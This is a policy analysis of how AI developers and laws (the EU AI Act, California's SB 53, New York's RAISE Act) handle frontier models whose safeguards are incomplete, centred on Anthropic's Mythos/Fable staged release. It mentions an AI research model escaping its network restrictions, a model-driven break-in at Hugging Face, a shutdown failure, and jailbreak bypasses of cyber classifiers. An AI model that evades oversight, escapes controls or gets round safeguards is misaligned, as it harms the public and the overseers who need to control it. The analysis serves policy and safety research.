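In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. It was no longer certain that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 "for the time being". It also began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to help it find attacks that run across many requests. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner.

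### The interim clause of 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, contains the most explicit company rule for this situation. If Anthropic determined that a model required the ASL-3 safeguards but could not implement them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic could use substitutes for the ASL-3 standard that were faster or simpler to implement, provided they gave "the same level of assurance". The examples for a model in use were blocking its responses, switching to a less capable model for one subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. To guard against theft, Anthropic could move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network that met the ASL-3 standard.

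The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the substitutes and shared their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had to tell the board and the Trust about the full safeguards before deployment, but the clause set no deadline for sharing the plan for the substitutes, which Anthropic had tested less.

According to a footnote, Anthropic would choose whichever option changed customers' experience least, among those that met the safety criteria. This rule is reasonable if the criteria are firm, but if they depend on judgement, it gives the people applying them a reason to decide that the least disruptive option is safe enough.

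If no substitute was adequate, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The model could return once Anthropic met the deployment standard. If the failure was in security, Anthropic would delete the weights. This harsher response makes sense because withdrawing a model stops customers from misusing it but doesn't stop thieves from stealing it. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely. It set no deadline for concluding that the substitutes had failed, so a company reluctant to delete an expensive model could have kept looking for a better substitute.

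The clause depended on each capability threshold having a required standard against which Anthropic could measure a substitute. Version 3.0 changed that in February 2026. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that it must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that the policy now puts more emphasis on the overall level of risk. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for a group of existing protections, and it describes Mythos Preview's safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons as "equal to or stronger than" its historical ASL-3 protections. But because most thresholds now lead only to recommendations for the industry, a missing safeguard no longer clearly obliges Anthropic to find an equivalent or withdraw the model.

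### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework has no interim clause, so OpenAI must wait until a High model's safeguards are sufficient before deploying it. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend better ones or "alternative deployment conditions", such as a smaller release.

That flexibility matters because OpenAI counts restricted access as a safeguard in its own right. To show that it has dealt with a route to harm, OpenAI can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous capability, that monitors will stop them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. It could therefore release a High model to a trusted group and regard its safeguards as complete for that release. Anthropic's 2025 clause treated substitutes as temporary and still required the company to meet the full standard. OpenAI would have no such outstanding obligation,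 although it would need to make a new judgement for a wider release.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the last one compares it with a developer that, by assumption, has done too little.

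Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. On paper, this is the strictest of the three rules because the safety case must come before the launch. How strict it is in practice depends on whether a preview for a few partners counts as a launch and how complete a safety case the reviewers accept.

### The restricted release of Mythos

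Anthropic first tested staged access on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, the company gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

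The partners could use the model only for defensive security. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, the partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. A third-party summary of the safety report, also titled *Project Glasswing*, adds that classifiers monitored these trusted users for misuse but did not block their requests.

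Anthropic did not restrict the model under the interim clause. It had already replaced that version of its policy, and it wrote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Even the 2025 policy would not clearly have required the restriction, because it had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks. In that policy, Anthropic promised only to keep assessing cyberattack capabilities and to consider tiered access or phased releases. Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required, but it could also have ended the restriction without breaking them.

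| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Main condition or change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Just over 50 organisations gained Mythos Preview | Defensive security only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations gained it | Each had to meet security requirements first |
| 9 June | The public gained Fable 5; existing partners could move to Mythos 5 | Classifiers and fallback for the public; cyber safeguards lifted for partners |
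| 12 June | Everyone lost both models | US export controls |
| 1 July | The public regained Fable 5; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 | A stricter cyber classifier for Fable 5 |
| 21 August | Customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, gained Mythos 5 | Access through the product |
| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals could apply | Three tiers of access |
| 30 November | Verified US public-sector security teams gained Mythos 5.2 | Access through a government cloud service |

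The argument for giving defenders a head start was that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. The 150 organisations it added that month came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

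On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of the model would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Seven days later it called its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Anthropic may have finished the work that week, since it later said it had doubled the number of staff on the problem in the month before launch. It may also have accepted less precision, because on 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked a good deal of harmless work. Outsiders had no published pass mark to help them decide between these explanations.

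Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals, but because it could not check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models and that weaker models could do the same work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

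In 2025, Anthropic treated withdrawing a released model as a remote possibility. A government order later caused a withdrawal, and the vetted defenders lost access along with the public. A developer that relies on staged access therefore needs to be able to end one group's access without ending the others'.

From August, Anthropic widened access mainly through products and verification programmes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Claude Security, then in public beta for enterprise customers, began scanning code with Mythos 5. This appears to be a fairly safe way to widen access, if customers receive scan results and cannot direct the model freely. In October, Anthropic moved the original Glasswing partners into the "Specialized Access" tier of its new verification programme. In November, it extended access to public-sector teams and included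 its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, as announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Staged access can disadvantage some defenders even when nobody misuses the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may face the same attackers as a large bank, but is less likely to get early access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools. Extending access to that many would reduce the unfairness but make careful vetting much harder.

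### Can a company know that a substitute is as good?

A substitute safeguard might protect people as well as the full safeguard but give less assurance because it has been tested less thoroughly. If nobody has tested the full safeguard on the new model, the company has no result to compare the substitute with.

Anthropic's 2025 clause also had a logical problem. The ASL-3 deployment standard was mostly a list of things for Anthropic to demonstrate. Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, and show both that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently and that it could find and repair breaches quickly. The standard did not specify how many hours of red-teaming were enough or what result counted as a pass. Any substitute that satisfied the whole list would have met the standard itself, so Anthropic would not have needed the clause. To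 use a substitute that fell short of the list, Anthropic needed some other reason to believe that it was just as good.

The claim of equal assurance is sometimes believable, because a crude measure can need less evidence. When Opus 4.8 answers a biology question in place of Fable 5, the user gets no more help than Opus can give, and Anthropic already has evidence about Opus. Anthropic still has to show that the classifier recognises biology, even when an attacker disguises it, but not that the classifier can tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. Similarly, one isolated network is easier to check than a whole company's computers.

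It is much harder to believe for vetting, since a company cannot test what its customers intend. OpenAI suggests checking whether red-teamers can create accounts without detection, which tests identity checks but not motives. For trust-based access more broadly, it mainly suggests expanding the group of users gradually while watching for abuse, which makes the release part of the test.

A clean record among a small group of users is also limited evidence about a wider release. Suppose 200 organisations have used a model and none has misused it. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of misuse could be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by 200) at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 organisations would include about 1,500 misusers. The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed any misuse and that later users resemble the first ones. The second assumption is doubtful,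 because companies usually start with the users they trust most.

Tests of filters are more informative but also have limits. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, offering to pay outsiders for finding flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques with single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none. However, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before people used them widely.

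That is a sensible aim, but it makes the speed of detection part of the safeguard, and counting the hours of failed attacks on a filter does not measure that speed. The episode with the Amazon researchers also showed that a company and a government can react very differently to the same bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily people can find it, and how easily they can turn it into an attack. With a common scale, developers could at least compare a substitute and a full safeguard by the severity of the jailbreaks that get through each.

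### An invented example

Companies often combine provisional safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a model would receive 1,000 harmful requests a month if anyone could use it. Vetting users cuts that number by 80%, to 200. A filter stopped 90% of harmful requests when tested on the full range of them.

If the two safeguards fail independently, the filter also stops 90% of the 200 remaining requests. That leaves 20 of the original 1,000, a combined reduction of 98%.

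But the people who get past vetting may also be the ones who know how to get past a filter. A professional criminal with a convincing false company is likely to disguise requests better than a bored teenager would. In the worst case, all 100 requests that the filter would have missed come from people who pass the vetting.

| How the failures overlap | Share of the 200 requests the filter stops | Harmful requests that succeed | Combined reduction |
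|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20 | 98% |
| Partly overlapping | 75% | 50 | 95% |
| Completely overlapping | 50% | 100 | 90% |

With complete overlap, five times as many harmful requests succeed as predicted by the calculation that assumes independence. Vetting then adds nothing, because the filter alone would also let 100 through. The successful requests may also be more dangerous, since they come from the most capable attackers.

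Now suppose the company switches the filter off for vetted users so they can do legitimate security work. All 200 requests then get through, and the reduction falls to 80% unless monitoring stops some of them. A stolen account has a similar effect.

A company can find out roughly which row of the table it is in by having one skilled red team apply for access under a false identity and, if it gets through the vetting, attack the filter. Testing the vetting and the filter with separate teams would not reveal whether the same attackers can defeat both. Until the company has run a combined test, it should not simply multiply the two failure rates in a safety case.

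### Signs that the arrangement is failing

The clearest warning sign is a provisional safeguard with no end date. The 2025 clause allowed substitutes to stay until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, however long that took, and did not extend the yearly review of Anthropic's full safeguards to them. An expiry date would help, especially if Anthropic could renew the safeguard only with new evidence. Vetted access to Mythos-class models has lasted since April 2026 and may well be permanent, which is defensible if Anthropic justifies and tests it as a permanent safeguard.

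Weakening the safeguards after launch is harder to judge. Anthropic said from the start that Fable 5's filters were too broad and that it would narrow them, but in June it made one of them stricter. With the next version in September, it reported steps to address customer feedback on safeguards and data retention (*Anthropic's Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Customers who complain that a filter blocks ordinary work are often right. A company that loosened a filter without repeating the attacks it had used to justify the original would be more worrying. Outsiders could check this if companies published results from before and after each change.

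A safety case may also never appear. With the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a detailed report on the risk that the model might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. The report did not cover misuse by hackers, the main reason for restricting the model. Anthropic described the model's cyber abilities elsewhere and later published test results for Fable 5's safeguards, but these do not amount to a safety case.

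Staged access also makes it harder to say when such an argument is due. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* contends that Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks later than its policy required. Anthropic dated the release to 7 April but also said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If the deadline depends on the public announcement, a developer can give a model to dozens of organisations before it has to give anyone an explanation. Counting from the date the first outside user gets access would prevent this.

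## What laws in force require during the interim period

Developers cannot rewrite a law the way Anthropic could drop its own interim clause in February 2026. The laws that matter most at present are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU rules come closest to settling what a developer may do before its safety argument is complete. The state laws mostly require each developer to keep the commitments in its own framework.

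### What a developer must send the EU, and when

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 52(1), the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities. The notice therefore doesn't establish whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

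The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on the following timetable.

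| What the developer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Confirm its safety framework | Within four weeks of the Article 52(1) notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Submit a Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update the report after a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model goes on the market |
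| Update the report when something else undermines it | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

The framework deadlines mainly affect newcomers. A developer with a confirmed framework would usually have met those deadlines before it began its next model, so they would not delay a release.

### Acceptable risk as the condition for proceeding

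The Code's central rule is much stricter than the timetable. A developer may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safety or security measures, and then repeat the whole risk assessment. This repeat assessment is a more demanding condition for restarting than those OpenAI set itself in September 2026, although the developer still judges the result.

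The same duties apply when a developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. In a case like Astra's, where the determination came weeks after OpenAI's first doubts, the developer could not use the missing determination as a reason to do nothing under the Code. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that attackers get around. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability would therefore struggle to call the risk acceptable without adding protections.

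Provisional safeguards can satisfy the rule, because the rule depends on the level of risk and not on whether the developer has finished every planned safeguard. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview could comply if the developer had good grounds for judging the risk from that group of users acceptable.

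How much the rule constrains a developer depends on what level of risk counts as acceptable, which the developer itself proposes. It defines tiers of risk in its own framework and justifies how it uses them. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The Code sets no common limit that every model must stay below, but the AI Office sees the unredacted framework and can object, so a developer can't choose any standard it likes.

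The rule is also weaker before release. A developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again when later events undermine the first one or a six-monthly update is due. During training and early staff use, it can rely on lighter, often automated tests at points it chooses, and go further only if the results warrant it. It could therefore judge the risks of training and internal use acceptable on fairly little evidence.

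OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the Code, has a narrow scope. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally". The research model that got past its network restrictions in September might fall under that exception, but the text doesn't make this clear. It is also unclear how firmly the Act covers a model that its developer never puts on the EU market.

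### When the full report is late

The Model Report resembles a safety case. In it, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed. The developer must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, and include the test results and any available reports from outside evaluators.

A developer that has not finished the report can submit it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must also provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the full justification and anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks, such as reasoning that is harder for people to read. The detailed results and the description of the safeguards can come later in the full report.

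This is the only provision in these laws written for a release that comes before the paperwork is complete. The developer must work out its argument before release and can delay only the evidence. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have a justification it can't properly check while customers are already using the model. That is a weakness, but the period has a fixed end, which Anthropic's 2025 clause on substitute safeguards lacked.

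The Code sets a looser deadline for reporting dangers that emerge after release. If outsiders connect a model to new tools and it becomes much better at hacking, for example, the developer has a "reasonable" time to update its report, with no fixed number of days. This deadline applies only to the report, and the developer would still have to restrict or withdraw the model if it no longer judged the risks acceptable.

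### Enforcement in Europe so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release and that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

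The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

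By late November the Commission was still gathering information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

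The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the Commission depends on those declarations. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has full enforcement powers, but this case suggests it has not fully used them.

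### California's SB 53

SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it does not cover a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability with less computing power. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law has no equivalent of the EU rule on acceptable risk, so after a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may continue training it, use it internally and release it, as long as the developer makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework.

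A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require the assessments to reach a particular result, so a developer could disclose a high remaining risk and still release the model, unless its framework ruled that out.

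Under SB 53, this explanation is due by the day the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A release to a few dozen selected partners should therefore count as deployment, but letting a red team attack the model would not.

The rules on internal use are much lighter. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The words "any assessment" don't clearly oblige a developer to assess each new model before staff use it. A short interim period could also begin and end between two summaries. Less than a month passed between OpenAI's first announcement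 about Astra and the model's release.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines those incidents narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face break-in triggered no duty under the law. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake.

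In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This would have addressed the part of the interim period that the law covers least. The legislative session was in its last days, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. SB 53 also gives the state no power to halt a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement, according to *Toward a Federal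 Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53's strongest requirement for the interim period is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer can be fined for failing to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

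Suppose a developer's framework, like Anthropic's in 2025, requires it to withdraw a model if no substitute safeguard gives the same assurance as the full one. If the developer kept selling the model during the interim period without an adequate substitute, it would break California law, and the state could enforce what began as a voluntary promise. SB 53 would protect the company's risk staff from retaliation if they reported the violation to the Attorney General.

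But the law doesn't require the developer to include such a clause. A competitor could promise only to "take appropriate measures" while its safeguards are incomplete. Suppose both companies release equally dangerous models with the same weak filter and leave them on sale for a month. The developer with the clause has broken a specific promise and could owe $1 million, while the competitor can argue that a weak filter was an appropriate measure. The law punishes the company that made the more useful commitment, which gives both companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

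A developer can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. As the law is worded, the developer could relax a clause, release a model the next day that the old clause would have blocked, and explain the change a month later. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Vague wording in the framework makes that defence easier too.

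OpenAI, for example, names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, rather than the better-known Preparedness Framework. Only the Preparedness Framework contains a promise to halt further development at the Critical threshold. The governance framework describes its highest cyber tier the same way the Preparedness Framework describes Critical cyber capability, but its safeguard rules do not require a halt at that tier. Under those rules, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable.

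OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents. It uses the Preparedness Framework to develop its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements and doesn't depend on legal definitions. But the Preparedness Framework also contains OpenAI's firmest promise about the interim period, a promise to halt, and California would find it harder to enforce than the other document. To penalise OpenAI for breaking that promise, the Attorney General would probably first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework that SB 53 requires.

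### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these provisions came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law. It argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for a model at this level, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

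OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were required only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had published that reading in the safety report released with the model. Indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

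Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI had released the model with some protections. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the company had held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and had limited high-risk security uses to vetted professionals. Those limits address misuse by people, whereas the dispute was about safeguards against the model itself.

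OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but the timing is a problem because it published the reading together with the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It classified the model as High because it could not rule out the cyber capability, but did not apply the safeguards because it saw no sign of autonomy, which it could not measure reliably. A framework that placed the burden of proof on the developer for both capabilities would have led to a different result.

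The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, basically that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. If OpenAI's defence holds, the law requires even less, because a company could decide what an unclear plan means on the day it releases a model.

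In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for the Astra releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is simpler because outsiders can check whether a company has published a document much more easily than whether a model is autonomous.

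### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law closely follows California's. It uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and it also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and publish a report by the time they release a model. The amended text (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) differs from California's law in a few ways that matter for the interim period.

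New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, safeguards and internal use, while SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach. This gives New York a better basis for objecting to a vague interim clause. A developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. But the law defines an incident the same way California's does, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably go unreported under this law as well.

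From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contact details, and a developer can file one without showing that its model is safe. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office that will run the scheme can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information about the interim period without a new law.

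Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). CSIS reports that the law requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York leave up to the developer.

### The federal executive order of June 2026

No federal statute governs the interim period. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House briefly considered government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would let companies release models with serious security implications only after the models had been "proven safe". According to CSIS, the final order in June instead created only a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before release.

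The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This testing could give a developer useful evidence for a safety case. But the order does not require a safety case, and because the framework is voluntary, it does not require a developer to submit a model, wait for the results or pause if they are bad.

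That same month, the government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which showed that the government could act without such a rule. The controls were far stronger than anything in the executive order, but they gave developers no standard to prepare for.

The table compares what each instrument allows during the interim period.

| Instrument | Continue training | Use internally | Release with provisional safeguards | Pause |
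|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that sign the Code | Only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | Only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | Only after a full assessment finds the risk acceptable; full report up to 15 business days late | Required until the developer judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Allowed unless the developer's framework forbids it | Allowed on the same terms; confidential summaries, normally every three months | Allowed on the same terms; public report by release | Required only if the framework promises one |
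| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a disclosure statement on file | As in California, but the state must agree to a different reporting schedule | As in California | As in California |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | No condition | No condition | No condition; the developer may offer the government early access | Not required |

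## What draft laws would require

Under current law, a developer mostly decides for itself whether it may proceed after a model crosses a capability threshold. Several draft laws would give at least part of that decision to someone else. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

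The main difference between the drafts is what happens if the government does nothing. Under an approval rule, the developer must wait until the reviewer agrees. Under deemed approval, the developer may proceed if the reviewer has not decided by a deadline. If the government has only a power to block, the developer may proceed at once and continue until the government stops it. The default matters because evidence is incomplete during the interim period, so a reviewer will often be unable to approve or refuse with confidence.

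### SB 1047, the bill California vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered more of the interim period than most of its successors. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm.

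According to the legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), the bill would also have required reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, and banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen development.

The bill would therefore have given a developer fairly clear instructions for the interim period. The developer could have continued to train and test the model, but could not have let its programmers use it for everyday work if the risk was unreasonable. The bill had no review period, so a regulator would have had no deadline to meet. The developer would have first judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and auditors and possibly a court would have checked that judgement later.

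The exemption for training and evaluation looks less safe now than it did in 2024. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was being evaluated at the time, so only the bill's security and shutdown duties would have helped.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

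In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill would address the kind of shutdown failure that OpenAI had in September, but it would not settle whether a developer may use a model while its safety case is unfinished.

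### Approval before release

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would assess the models, so the government would not have to do all the testing.

Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes how this worked for GPT-5.6 in summer 2026. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for trusted partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No statute set a standard or deadline for that decision.

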